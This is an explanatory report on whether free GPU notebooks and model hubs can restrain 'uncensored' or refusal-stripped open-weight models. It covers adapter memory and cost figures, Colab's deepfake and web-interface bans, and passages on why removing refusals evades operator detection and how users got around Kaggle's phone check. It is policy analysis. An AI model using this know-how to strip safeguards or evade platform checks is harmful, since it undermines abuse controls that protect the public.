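# Free GPU notebooks and model hubs as control points for modified AI models

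## How a modified model is made, shared and run

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and image generators is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what it computes from any input. A company that has trained a model can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them. A model whose weights anyone can download and run is called an open-weight model. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone who has the weights can change them, combine them with another model's or convert them to a different format, and then publish the result, which is called a derivative model.

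Changing a model requires a graphics processor (GPU), and publishing one requires somewhere to host a file of several gigabytes. Hobbyists and students often have neither, but two kinds of service provide them. Notebook platforms such as Google Colab and Kaggle let users run code on the provider's machines through a browser, with some free GPU time. Model hubs such as Hugging Face, Civitai and ModelScope let users upload models and download other people's. Because so much of this activity runs through a handful of companies, people ask whether those companies could control it, most often in the case of safety-stripped models. These are derivatives from which someone has deliberately removed the trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Their makers usually call them "uncensored" or "abliterated".

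A model can be "open-weight" without being "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, also expects disclosure about the training data, and developers have become less willing to give it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. A host therefore often has no record of what data a model was trained on.

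### Refusals, and the ways to change a model

Developers teach a language model to refuse requests late in its training. They first train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which produces a model that will continue almost any text. Further training on example conversations and on ratings of its answers then teaches it to follow instructions and decline certain requests. The resulting tendency to refuse is spread through the same weights that encode the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry. A company serving a model from its own machines can add filters and watch for abuse, but those filters are separate code, and anyone running the weights on their own computer can leave them out. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the refusals themselves with little money or skill.

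Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. It needs far less data and computing than the original training because the model already has general abilities, and fine-tuning only has to shift its behaviour. Most fine-tuning is unrelated to safety, such as adapting a model to medical notes, Finnish or a house style.

Adapters further reduce the computing resources that fine-tuning needs. A language model's weights are stored in large tables called matrices. The most common kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each original matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, under 1% of that. The adapter is a small file that is useless without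 its base model. A user can load it on top of the base model or merge it permanently into the base model's weights.

Merging combines two or more models by arithmetic on their weights. In the simplest version, a user takes a weighted average, αW₁ + (1−α)W₂, of each pair of corresponding matrices. This requires no training, but it generally works only when the models descend from the same base. The merged model can inherit traits from each parent, which makes ancestry hard to trace after a few generations.

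Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with eight billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, with some loss of quality. The smaller file fits on an ordinary laptop. Longpre and colleagues found that the average model downloaded in 2025 had 17 times as many parameters as in 2020, and that the use of quantization had risen fivefold.

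### From base weights to a user's computer

Suppose a company releases an eight-billion-parameter language model. It uploads the base weights to Hugging Face and perhaps also to ModelScope, Alibaba's hub in China. Hugging Face stores the model in a repository, a folder that keeps a history of every change. The uploader describes the model's purpose and limitations on a page called a model card.

A hobbyist who wants a version of the model that behaves differently can make one in a notebook on Colab or Kaggle, both owned by Google, which provide free use of a GPU for a few hours. The code usually comes from GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing software. The notebook downloads the base weights from the model hub, runs the modification, and saves a new set of weights, or just an adapter, to the notebook provider's disk.

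To share the result, she has to upload it somewhere public, most obviously the hub the base model came from. She creates a repository under her own account, uploads the files and may write a model card. She is now a producer, meaning an account that makes and publishes an original derivative. If she has removed the model's refusals, she is a producer of a safety-stripped model. If she had been working on an image model, she might have chosen Civitai, which specialises in image models and in adapters that add a style, a character or a person's likeness.

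Often a stranger then redistributes the model. Redistributors are accounts that repackage other people's models, usually by quantizing them into the formats that popular desktop programs read. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues attribute the largest share of downloads, 16.4%, to lmstudio-community, which publishes ready-to-run conversions for the desktop program LM Studio. DeepSeek's own account came second with 9.6%, and comfy, which supplies files packaged for the image-generation program ComfyUI, came third with 5.4%. So a user may get a model from an account that neither trained nor modified it, and the hobbyist's original repository may be only one of several places that host her work.

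The last step is to run the model, either on the user's own machine or on someone else's server. To run it locally, the user downloads it with a program such as Ollama, which fetches a model from its own library or from Hugging Face with a single command and then runs it. Nobody else sees what the user asks. A model on a server can be used through a web page. Hugging Face offers this through widgets on a model's page, paid access through outside computing companies, and Spaces, which are demo apps that run in the browser. A Space can use ZeroGPU, a pool of Nvidia processors that the company assigns to demos only while they need them.

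Some hubs let users run models online, while others only store the files. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) compared eleven services as they stood in November 2023. On Hugging Face, visitors could query models directly or from their own programs. On Civitai, they could do so through partner companies. GitHub and the model section of Kaggle only stored files. A host that runs a model can switch it off for everyone at once, but it has no control over copies that people have already downloaded.

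The hub is involved at almost every stage of this process. It supplies the base weights, hosts the modified model and its repackaged copies, and sometimes runs them. The notebook platform is used at only one stage, for a few hours.

### Hugging Face and its sale to Nvidia

Hugging Face started in New York in 2016 as a chatbot company and later turned to hosting models. Gorwa and Veale counted over 300,000 model repositories on the platform in August 2023. Three years later, it had more than 3 million repositories and more than 18 million users, including more than 200,000 companies, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026).

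A small share of those models accounts for most downloads. Of the 1.88 million models Longpre and colleagues counted on the site, 851,000 had reached 200 downloads, and these made up 97.6% of all downloads. The 200 most popular models of each week from June 2020 to August 2025 came to only 2,875 different models, which accounted for about half of all downloads. A hub could feasibly examine its most popular models closely, but examining all of them would be much harder.

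In a post dated 3 September 2026, Huang announced that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *Nvidia’s $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang’s vision*, Estrada (2026) calculated that the price was about 86 times Hugging Face's annualized revenue of roughly $150 million. She read it as payment more for a position at the centre of open AI than for the existing business. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to retaining staff. Huang promised that the platform would stay open to models from every developer and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it.

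Regulators had not cleared Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face by 4 December, but the companies still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*). Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that a brief upheaval in Nvidia's leadership in November had not derailed the plan. In late October, the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use Hugging Face to hurt rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The department had then announced neither a challenge nor a "second request", the demand for more documents that opens an in-depth merger review (方, 2026, *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*).

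### What makes a service a chokepoint

The Justice Department's worry is about competition, but it rests on the same property that interests people who want to restrain harmful models. A chokepoint is a service that so many users depend on that a rule applied there affects most of an activity. Whether a given service is one comes down to three tests:

- Do most of the people engaged in the activity pass through it?
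- Can it tell the activity in question from everything else its users do?
- Would it cost those people much, in money, effort or audience, to go elsewhere?

A service can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, an electricity company serves nearly everyone who trains a model at home but does not know which of its customers are doing so.

Hugging Face looks strongest on the first test. Longpre and colleagues call it the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models, and its size is consistent with that. However, their figures show how downloads are divided within Hugging Face, not its share of downloads worldwide, and four of the nine authors work for the company. Its share of safety-stripped models could also be larger or smaller than its share of models in general.

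Telling one activity from another is harder, because the hub has little information about the models it stores. Longpre and colleagues had to hire annotators to record the ancestry, training methods and languages of the most popular models, since the site's metadata often lacked them. Parameter counts were available for only 23.6% of models, so the researchers estimated the rest from file sizes.

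Model files can also be hosted outside hubs. When Meta limited its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, people soon put the weights on BitTorrent, a network in which users pass files directly to one another. Gorwa and Veale also describe Shoggoth, a marketplace launched that year on similar technology, explicitly to make moderation impossible. A torrent lacks a hub's search, download counts, one-line loading from other software, and millions of people already browsing. A producer who leaves Hugging Face mostly loses audience, which matters a great deal to someone who wants to be known but hardly at all to someone who wants to pass a file to ten acquaintances.

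Gorwa, a political scientist, and Veale, a law scholar, made the best-known general argument for treating hubs as a place to apply rules, or a "regulatory access point". Model marketplaces, their name for hubs and similar sites, already decide what to host, under what conditions and how visibly. Gorwa and Veale therefore expect governments and pressure groups to make demands of these sites, as they did of social networks. But the two scholars think models are harder to moderate than posts, because a model is both content and an open-ended tool.

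Researchers have shown that GPT-J, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, had memorised at least 1% of its training data, and a user can retrieve such passages with a suitable prompt. Models also reconstruct things that no single document contained, such as an artist's style or a biography pieced together from scattered facts. Nobody can see any of this by looking at a weights file, the way a moderator can look at a photograph, and a hub may learn of it only once a model is in wide use.

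In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a section of the forum 4chan known for hateful content, and uploaded the result to Hugging Face. When the company blocked access, one user objected that "a model is a tool". The objection has some force, because the same model could be used to harass people or to help a researcher build a hate speech detector. Gorwa and Veale describe three things a host could judge instead: the intended use, as declared in the model card or title; realised misuse, once somebody reports it; or potential use, given what the model can do. They compare these to legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. Intended use is by far the easiest to check, since finding misuse requires monitoring what happens outside the site, and assessing potential use requires testing the model.

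Safety-stripped language models count almost entirely as tools. Removing a model's refusals adds no knowledge, so the information available from the stripped version was already in the original. A host searching such a model for forbidden content would find roughly what it would find in the reputable base model it also hosts. The stated purpose of answering every question covers both security testing and abuse.

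Gorwa and Veale think hubs are not capable of inspecting everything they host, and propose that outsiders do part of the work by filing standard "evidence packs" that document what a model can do or how someone has misused it. Their reasoning relied on the hubs' limited resources. Civitai, for example, reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023. That argument would be weaker for Hugging Face under Nvidia, the world's most valuable company. Huang's announcement lists safety and model evaluation among the things Nvidia can help improve, but gives no budget or staff numbers for either.

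## What a free GPU notebook makes possible, and for whom

A free notebook is the cheapest place to make a modified model that a hub can then host. How large a model it can handle depends mostly on its GPU's memory, which has to hold the weights and everything that training adds to them at once. Free notebooks generally come with 16 GB GPUs, which is enough to train an adapter for a model with eight billion parameters but not to retrain the whole model. The strongest open-weight models do not fit at all.

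### What the free tiers offer

According to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a free Colab notebook can run for at most 12 hours, and less if demand is high or the user has been using Colab heavily. Google changes the GPU types, idle timeouts and overall quotas from time to time and does not publish them. It says this flexibility helps it afford to offer the service for free.

Free users usually get an Nvidia T4, a data-centre card from 2018. Google Cloud's *NVIDIA P100 end of support* lists the T4 with 16 GB of memory. *Colab GPUs Features & Pricing* (2024), a blog post with prices from March 2026, gives the usable amount as about 15 GB. Free Colab sessions disconnect after about 90 minutes without activity, according to Thunder Compute, a company that rents out GPUs.

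Kaggle is more predictable. It gives each user about 30 GPU hours a week, in sessions of up to 12 hours. Its product manager mentioned the weekly figure years ago in an article for Nvidia, and the rental companies Thunder Compute and Spheron still gave it in late 2026. Users can choose either one P100 (an older 16 GB card) or two T4s, according to the Kaggle guide from RAPIDS, a set of data-science libraries for Nvidia GPUs. Kaggle asks for a phone number but not a credit card. It also has much larger processors, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, but Kaggle's *Kernels Commands* warns that some of its hardware is only for entrants to particular competitions or for Kaggle administrators.

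Hugging Face offers more memory but far less time. On ZeroGPU, its shared pool for demos, a program gets 48 GB by default, but a free account gets five minutes of GPU use a day, according to Hugging Face's *Spaces ZeroGPU*, or 35 minutes a week against Kaggle's 30 hours. Each use of the GPU can last up to 60 seconds unless the developer asks for longer. These limits suit people demonstrating a finished model much better than people training one.

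Other free offers are smaller or harder to get:

- **Amazon** closed SageMaker Studio Lab to new customers on 30 July 2026, though existing users can keep using it, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Studio Lab*. At launch it offered four GPU hours per session and required neither a credit card nor an Amazon cloud account, as ZDNet's *AWS rolls out SageMaker Studio Lab, a free ML service for beginners* reported. Its 15 GB storage limit, which appears in AWS's *Studio Lab availability change*, is slightly too small for the 16-bit weights of an eight-billion-parameter model.
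- **Alibaba Cloud** has a free trial. A notebook that is still running when the trial runs out switches automatically to paid billing, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Create a DSW instance*. One of the machines the trial covers has a single Nvidia A10, a 24 GB card.
- **Databricks**, a data-analysis company, includes some GPU use in its Free Edition. When a user hit the limit in July 2026, as described by shailesh-sakule, in *GPU quota exceeded in Databricks Free Edition*, another forum member replied that there was no fixed, documented quota.

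Google Cloud is also retiring the GPU models behind Google's free notebook services. It set 15 September 2026 as the cut-off for the P100 and will shut down its T4s on 1 August 2027. The notices do not mention Kaggle or free Colab, although the T4 notice covers Colab Enterprise, a paid product. Google may be treating its free services separately, since Thunder Compute still described Kaggle's quota as time on a P100 in October.

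The P100 is becoming less useful because PyTorch, the software most people use to train models, will stop publishing ready-made builds for that generation of chips from version 2.15, according to PyTorch's *Notice*. P100 users will have to stay on an older version or compile their own. Google Cloud recommends replacing the T4 with cards that have 24 or 96 GB. Free users could do considerably more with either, but Google might instead give them fewer GPU hours or none.

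### The memory needed for an eight-billion-parameter model

At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 16 GB, which fills a T4's memory before training starts. At 4 bits, it takes up only about 4 GB.

Full fine-tuning needs much more than the weights, because every weight can change and the training program has to keep several numbers for each one. With the most common method, the Adam optimiser in mixed precision, these are:

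- the weight itself (2 bytes)
- its gradient, which indicates how the error would respond to a small change in the weight (2 bytes)
- a more precise copy of the weight, so that rounding does not wipe out small changes (4 bytes)
- running averages of the gradient and of its square, which determine the size of the next change (4 bytes each)

This comes to 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB for the model, plus space for the intermediate results of each calculation. Programs can save memory by storing some of these numbers less precisely, but even at 6 bytes per parameter the total is 48 GB, three times the memory of a T4. At the standard 16 bytes, a 16 GB card could fully train a model with slightly under one billion parameters.

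Adapters avoid most of this memory use because the original weights stay fixed. The eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 has 32 layers, each with seven matrices that a LoRA adapter can modify. If the added matrices are 16 numbers wide, an adapter for all the original matrices has about 42 million trainable parameters, which take up about 0.7 GB at 16 bytes each.

The program can store the original weights at 4 bits each, and it needs no gradients or running averages for them. Before intermediate results, the job therefore takes about 4 + 0.7 = 4.7 GB, which leaves roughly 10 GB of a T4 for those results. They take up more memory when the training texts are longer or the program processes more of them at once.

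The same calculation gives a rough upper limit on model size for free notebooks. At 4 bits, a model with 20 billion parameters takes 10 GB and one with 30 billion takes 15 GB, which is all of a T4's usable memory. Adapter training on a single free card therefore stops being practical at around 20 billion parameters. Kaggle's pair of T4s can handle somewhat larger models if the software splits the model between them. Even a 96 GB card could not fully train an eight-billion-parameter model by the standard method, though it could train one with five billion.

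Time is less of a constraint. Training an adapter takes roughly six arithmetic operations per model parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), or 48 billion operations per token for an eight-billion-parameter model. A T4 can perform at most 65 trillion operations a second. At a third of that speed, it would process about 450 tokens a second, or nearly 20 million in a 12-hour session, enough for almost 40,000 training examples of 500 tokens each. Real runs may be slower, but many fine-tuning projects use far fewer examples.

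Saving the result is also fairly easy. Kaggle automatically kept up to 20 GB of a notebook's output in 2022, according to Packt's *Working and Learning with Kaggle Notebooks*. A 42-million-parameter adapter takes about 84 MB at 16 bits, and even the full eight-billion-parameter model would fit.

Users can merge or quantize models on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU, given enough memory and time. Restricting free GPUs would therefore have little effect on redistributors, who mostly convert models that other people have made.

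### Why the largest open models are out of reach

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is one of the strongest open-weight models. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists 753 billion parameters. Z.ai has also given a figure of 744 billion for this family of models, of which 40 billion are "active", as the chip research firm SemiAnalysis explains. Active parameters are the ones the model uses to process a given token. Using so few at a time saves a lot of computation but does not reduce the memory needed in the same way, because the next token may require different ones.

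No free notebook has nearly enough memory for a model with 753 billion parameters. At 4 bits, the parameters take about 377 GB, as much as 25 T4s can hold. At 16 bits they take 1.5 TB, and full training by the standard method would need about 12 TB.

GLM-5.3's page on Hugging Face listed 37 quantized versions but only three fine-tunes, despite 410,000 downloads in the previous month. This fits the arithmetic, but it is weak evidence that size discourages people from retraining a model, because GLM-5.3 is just a few months old and the site may not list every derivative.

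Free notebooks matter for small models but hardly at all for the most capable open ones, which limits what restrictions on free compute could achieve. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3's hacking skills developed faster than it had expected, and that the model scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Tighter rules on free Colab would do almost nothing to stop people from removing GLM-5.3's safeguards.

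Many safety-stripped models are still small, with 41% of catalogued entries having between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Many image models are small too. Stable Diffusion XL, a popular base for adapters, has about 3.5 billion parameters, so a free GPU is enough to train an adapter that reproduces a real person's likeness. Free compute probably matters more for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent, than for sophisticated cyberattacks.

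### What it costs to do without

Renting a suitable GPU is cheap. In October 2026 Thunder Compute advertised an RTX A6000 with 48 GB of memory for $0.35 an hour and an A100 with 80 GB for $1.09. In December Spheron advertised the faster H100 for $3.38 an hour. These prices are a rough guide, since they come from the sellers' own marketing articles and other companies may charge more. The table applies Thunder Compute's prices to the jobs above, leaving out the memory needed for intermediate results.

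| Job | Memory needed | Hardware that would hold it | Rental per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model, weights at 4 bits | about 5 GB | one T4 | free, or $0.35 for an A6000 |
| The same adapter, weights at 16 bits | about 17 GB | one A6000 | $0.35 |
| Full training of an 8-billion-parameter model | 128 GB | two A100s | $2.18 |
| Adapter for GLM-5.3, weights at 4 bits | over 377 GB | eight A100s | $8.72 |

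A 12-hour session on the A6000 would cost $4.20. Replacing Kaggle's 30 free weekly hours would cost $10.50 a week, or about $550 a year for someone who used them all. These figures overstate the value of the free hours, because the A6000 would finish the same work sooner than a T4.

The jobs that free notebooks cannot do are not very expensive. Ten hours of full training on two A100s would cost about $22, and a day on eight of them would cost about $210. Spreading a model as large as GLM-5.3 across several GPUs takes more skill than running a ready-made notebook. Free users cannot work with the largest models, but a hobbyist with a few hundred dollars and some experience can.

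People can also pay to stay on Colab. Google sells GPU time there in compute units, which cost about $0.10 each, and users with a positive balance are exempt from some of the rules for free sessions. ZeroGPU is a worse deal for long jobs, because subscribers who use up their daily quota pay $1 for every extra 10 minutes, or $6 an hour.

Buying a card makes sense only for heavier use. Nvidia launched the 16 GB version of its GeForce RTX 5060 Ti, a consumer gaming card, at $429 in April 2025. The same money would rent the A6000 for about 1,200 hours, or 41 weeks at Kaggle's 30 hours a week. This comparison leaves out electricity and the rest of the computer, and shop prices may differ. But many hobbyists already own a gaming PC with a suitable card, so their extra cost is close to zero.

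Free notebooks are therefore a weak chokepoint in terms of cost, because a person whom Google shuts out can do the same work elsewhere for a few dollars. Moving that person to a rental company could still have some effect on enforcement, since the company will often have a payment record and may have its own rules. Someone who moves to a home computer leaves no record with any provider.

### Who relies on free GPUs

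These small sums matter much more to some people than to others. A teenager or a student may have no bank card, and people in some countries have trouble paying foreign companies. Google says it wants to make Colab available to "as many students and under-resourced groups around the world as possible", but that is little evidence of who uses the service.

Public evidence about who uses free GPU notebooks is limited. Kaggle's product manager wrote in the article for NVIDIA that tens of thousands of people used the site's GPUs each month. That figure is several years old and is not broken down by country, income or purpose.

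There is better evidence of use by students, mainly from courses. The free course fast.ai links every lesson to a ready-made Kaggle notebook, according to its page *Kaggle*. HSF Training, which teaches software skills to particle physicists, has used Kaggle's GPUs for a tutorial. In 2023 the University of Notre Dame's *CSE 40657/60657* gave students instructions for using Kaggle's 30 hours of GPU time a week, so even students at a wealthy American university have had a use for it. There is no evidence from these courses of how many learners would have had to drop out without free GPUs.

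There is hardly any direct evidence about people in poorer countries. Climatematch Academy, an international course, recommends Kaggle in *Using Kaggle* to learners in China and other regions where Colab is hard to reach, but their difficulty is access to Colab, which may have nothing to do with money. Google used to give students and staff a free year of Colab's paid version, but only at US universities, and it no longer accepts new applicants.

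The evidence of hobbyist use comes mostly from the load it puts on the service. Google reports that free users commonly lose their sessions when they run web interfaces for generating content instead of working in the notebook. It calls these uses "popular and impressive" but too demanding for the free tier. Many of these users are presumably running image generators or chatbots for fun, though Google gives no numbers.

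There is also no good estimate of how many safety-stripped models people make on free notebooks. The models' size suggests that a large share could be made there, but they would also fit on a gaming PC or a cheap rented GPU. Producers who publish dozens of models seem the least likely to depend on a weekly quota, since they have the most reason to pay for something faster. If so, restricting free compute would mostly stop beginners and people without money, and established producers would continue.

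## How notebook operators restrict use

Companies that offer free GPU notebooks have rules about what people run on them. Most of these rules are meant to protect the computing resources, and they barely address what kind of model a user may make.

### What Colab and a competitor forbid

Google publishes Colab's rules in its FAQ, and every user must accept additional terms that make those rules binding (Google, 2024). The rules ban some activities for everyone using Google's machines, including paying customers. They ban others only for users without prepaid compute units, whose sessions Google may end without warning.

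The table shows both tiers as Google listed them in April 2024. In October 2026 Google still had the two tiers and explained them in the same words. The last column covers molab, a notebook service from the company marimo. Several items in marimo's *molab restrictions on use* (2026) match Colab's word for word.

| Activity | Colab, free | Colab, paid | molab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining cryptocurrency, cracking passwords, denial-of-service attacks | banned | banned | banned |
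| Torrents, unrelated file hosting, remote proxies | banned | banned | banned |
| Creating deepfakes | banned | banned | banned |
| "Subjectively problematic" media | not listed | not listed | banned |
| Controlling the machine remotely | session may end | allowed | session may end |
| Working mainly through another interface | session may end | allowed | session may end |
| Chess training, distributed computing | session may end | allowed | not listed |
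| Removing a model's refusals | not listed | not listed | not listed |

Google's free-tier restrictions cover chess training, which is not considered dangerous but can keep a GPU busy for days. This suggests that the restrictions are meant to conserve GPU time. Google says it does not end every session that involves a restricted use, because it tries to support as much as it reasonably can.

All of Colab's restrictions apply to "managed runtimes", meaning Google's own machines. Users can also connect the Colab page to their own computer, and Google recommends this to people who want to avoid Colab's limits.

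### Kaggle's phone check

Kaggle's most visible control is a check on the user's identity. Users must verify a phone number before they can use a GPU, according to the fast.ai course page *Kaggle*. Climatematch Academy tells its students that they also need a verified number for internet access and for working with others. Without internet access, a notebook cannot download a model from Hugging Face or upload one to it. Kaggle's standard competition rules also allow only one account per person, mainly to prevent cheating.

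A phone number is weak evidence of identity. A Kaggle engineer asked learners on the fast.ai forum why their verification codes were not arriving (Jerad, in *Have you had issues verifying your phone with Kaggle?*). Some replies recommended temporary numbers, and at least two people said these had worked. Another learner could not get a code while using a VPN, a service that hides where a connection comes from. So the check kept out some honest students and let through people Kaggle could not have traced. It is probably more effective at slowing down people who open accounts in bulk, because they need a new number for each account.

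marimo also restricts where users can come from. It refuses accounts from about two dozen countries and regions, including China, Russia and Iran, whatever their owners want to run. It can ban abusive accounts without notice, and it permanently deletes a suspended account and its data if the owner does not appeal within 14 days.

### The deepfake ban of May 2022

Google added "creating deepfakes" to Colab's list of banned activities between 14 and 24 May 2022, according to archived copies of the page cited in Business Insider India's *Google bans deepfakes on its machine-learning research product Colab* (2022). It did not change the other rules or announce the addition.

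Users discovered the restriction when their code stopped working normally. According to TechRadar's *Google is cracking down hard on deepfakes*, the first to notice was chervonij, a developer who worked on the face-swapping program DeepFaceLab. When he tried to train a model, Colab warned him that he "may be executing code that is disallowed" and could lose some access in future.

Other deepfake software kept running. For *Google bans deepfake-generating AI from Colab* (2022), TechCrunch ran another popular project and got no warning. Users reported the same for FaceSwap, one of DeepFaceLab's main rivals. TechCrunch inferred that Google was checking for specific blacklisted projects. That seems right, since a system that recognised face-swapping in general should have caught FaceSwap too.

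Google said it imposed the ban to prevent abuse. Its spokesperson told TechCrunch that the ban followed regular reviews of "abusive patterns" on Colab. Insider Apps' *Google has banned Colab from using deepfake AI* includes a longer version of the statement, in which Google said deepfakes had "a large potential to counter Google's AI principles". Google hoped eventually to tell abusive deepfakes from benign ones. Until then, people with harmless projects could ask Google Cloud, its paid computing business, to vet them.

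The timing fits this explanation. In the same month, the news site Motherboard published an investigation linking DeepFaceLab to malicious deepfake pornography, as Input's *Google quietly bans deepfakes on its Colab coding platform* noted. DeepFaceLab's GitHub page sent users to a deepfake pornography site for its main guide and for datasets, according to MediaPost's *Google Bans Training For Deepfakes In Colab, Distancing Project From Porn*. A Colab version of the program let people without a graphics card use it. Google did not mention the investigation, though, and may have decided before it came out.

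The other explanation is that deepfakes were using too much free compute. Matt Tora, who co-develops FaceSwap, took this view in The Decoder's *Google bans deepfake training in Colab*. He thought Google wanted to keep Colab available for AI researchers and had no ethical motive. He was sad that people lost a way to experiment with his code but found the decision understandable. Google's choice to target DeepFaceLab also fits his account, because it was much more widely used than FaceSwap and presumably took up more GPU time.

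The two motives are hard to separate from the outside, but the ban looks more like a measure against abuse. A shortage of free GPUs is a reason to restrict free users, but a poor reason to turn away paying customers, and the ban clearly covered them by April 2024. Its scope was less clear in 2022, when The Decoder could not tell whether it applied to Colab's paid versions.

Os Keyes, an adjunct professor at Seattle University, welcomed the ban but told TechCrunch that it showed "the poverty of relying on companies self-policing". Google had written the rule alone and could have dropped it without anyone else's agreement. Stricter policing of Colab could also hinder open research. TechCrunch pointed out that EleutherAI, the group behind GPT-J, had used the service to develop open language models. One of its members, Connor Leahy, had argued that researchers with few resources need access to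 such models to do their own safety work.

### The web-interface restriction of 2023

The next big restriction affected far more people. By early 2023 many hobbyists were using Colab to run Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models, through a program called stable-diffusion-webui. The notebook only started the program, and the user then worked in a separate web page with text boxes and buttons, without writing code.

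*部署至Google Colab* (2024), a Chinese-language software guide, reports that a Colab employee announced on Twitter on 21 April 2023 that running the program it covers would require a paid plan. According to the guide, Colab blocked free users as soon as it detected the program's name in their code. They got the same warning that DeepFaceLab users had seen a year earlier.

Google soon changed the warning. In the version that ats (2023) quoted in May, in *a new warning appears in colab*, Google said that Colab prioritises interactive notebook work and disallows some uses "when executing code without compute units", and that the user's balance was zero. ats had been told that paying would solve the problem and wanted to know what would happen when the units ran out. Google's support staff offered only a refund. According to the FAQ, paying users who exhaust their balance go back to the free-tier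 rules.

This was rationing, and Google has always presented it that way. Google cites the heavy load that these interfaces put on the service and its wish to help free users with programming. The design of the rule supports that explanation. The rule applies equally to landscapes and sexual images, and anyone can legitimately get around it by buying compute units. A free user who generates the same pictures by writing code in the notebook is not bypassing its interface.

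The restriction may still have prevented some abuse by making image generation less convenient for people with no money or programming skills, but there are no figures for how much. It certainly affected many people who were doing nothing harmful, which would be hard to justify for a rule aimed at abuse.

### What an operator can see

An operator has much more technical access to a notebook than it seems to use. Because the user's code runs on the operator's machine, the operator can in principle read that code, list the installed packages, examine the files on the disk, record which sites the machine contacts, and measure how hard and how long the GPU works. Google does not disclose which of these signals it checks. It told TechCrunch that it has automated systems for many types of abuse, and that describing these systems would help people evade them.

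The signals work well for some activities, such as cryptocurrency mining, which involves recognisable software, connections to known services and steady use of the processor. Deepfakes are harder to detect, but somebody who makes one usually runs a program built for the purpose. A notebook operator can look for that program instead of judging the video. This lessens the problem raised by Input, which argued that deepfake bans are practically impossible to enforce because nobody can say for certain whether a video is fake.

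Removing refusals is harder to recognise than either. Suppose one user is adapting an eight-billion-parameter model to write medical summaries, and another is training the same model to stop refusing. Both download the same weights from Hugging Face, install the same training libraries, use a T4 for a few hours and produce an adapter of about 84 MB. Their package lists, network records and GPU load could be identical. Some methods of removing refusals change the weights directly, without training, and may use so little GPU time that GPU load is even less useful for detecting them.

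Fine-tuning that removes safeguards differs from ordinary fine-tuning mainly in its training examples. An operator could scan for harmful requests followed by helpful answers, but it would need to read users' private data on a large scale. The results would also be ambiguous, because a developer teaching a model to refuse needs many of the same requests, and a researcher may deliberately remove a small model's safeguards to test a defence. Some people remove safeguards without meaning to. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

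When people use Colab's built-in AI assistant, Google collects their prompts and the related code, and human reviewers may read them. Google says it stores this material for up to 18 months in a way that prevents it from telling who provided it, so a reviewer who found something worrying could not trace it to an account from that record.

The easiest option is to look for the names of particular programs, as Google apparently did in 2022 and 2023. This would catch some beginners who use ready-made tools for removing refusals, but it would miss anyone whose code went by a different name, and it would also stop researchers who use the same tools. An operator could instead test the finished model with a set of harmful requests, which takes fairly little compute. But it would first have to work out which of the many files on its disks were models worth testing, and the user may have already moved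 the model elsewhere.

### Whether any operator forbids removing refusals

Neither Google's rules for Colab nor marimo's rules mention removing a model's safeguards. The closest rule is marimo's ban on "any kind of subjectively problematic media content", which is broad enough to cover many images and videos. But the ban applies to what a user produces, and someone who removes a language model's refusals without then using the model has not obviously produced any media.

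Colab users must also accept Google's general terms of service. Since 2024 these have forbidden "jailbreaking", or tricking an AI system into ignoring its restrictions, but only as an abuse of Google's own services. Applying this to another company's open-weight model, running on a machine that Google provides for running arbitrary code, would stretch the rule's meaning.

Some developers' licences forbid harmful uses of their models. Colab's additional terms leave compliance to the user, who is "solely responsible" for having the necessary rights to third-party material, which Google says it does not monitor or control. A developer could complain to Google about a broken licence, but the terms do not commit Google to looking for violations itself.

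An operator could easily add a sentence to its terms of use banning the removal of safeguards from models. The ban would give the operator clear grounds to act on a complaint, for example when a producer publicly thanks Colab for the compute. It would be much less useful for finding producers who don't say which service they used. Unless it made exceptions for research, it would also prohibit work that helps developers make safeguards harder to remove.

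### How users respond to restrictions

Users who lose access can open another account, pay, move to another provider or use their own computer. Google bans using multiple accounts to get around its limits, and marimo bans any attempt to circumvent its enforcement. Both rules depend on the company recognising that two accounts belong to the same person, which is difficult when accounts are free.

The 2023 restriction pushed people towards paid plans by design. In the forum thread *Since the shutdown of SD on Colab, is there any option*, one user with no money to spare feared that generating a few good images on an ordinary processor could take weeks or months. After a long setup, they found that their own graphics card, with only 2 GB of memory, could produce one in about a minute. This is only one case, and the user called themselves "one of the lucky ones", but it shows that free users can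 have more alternatives than they realise.

Strict rules on free notebooks could leave operators knowing less about the users most determined to continue, because people who move to a home computer leave no record with any provider.

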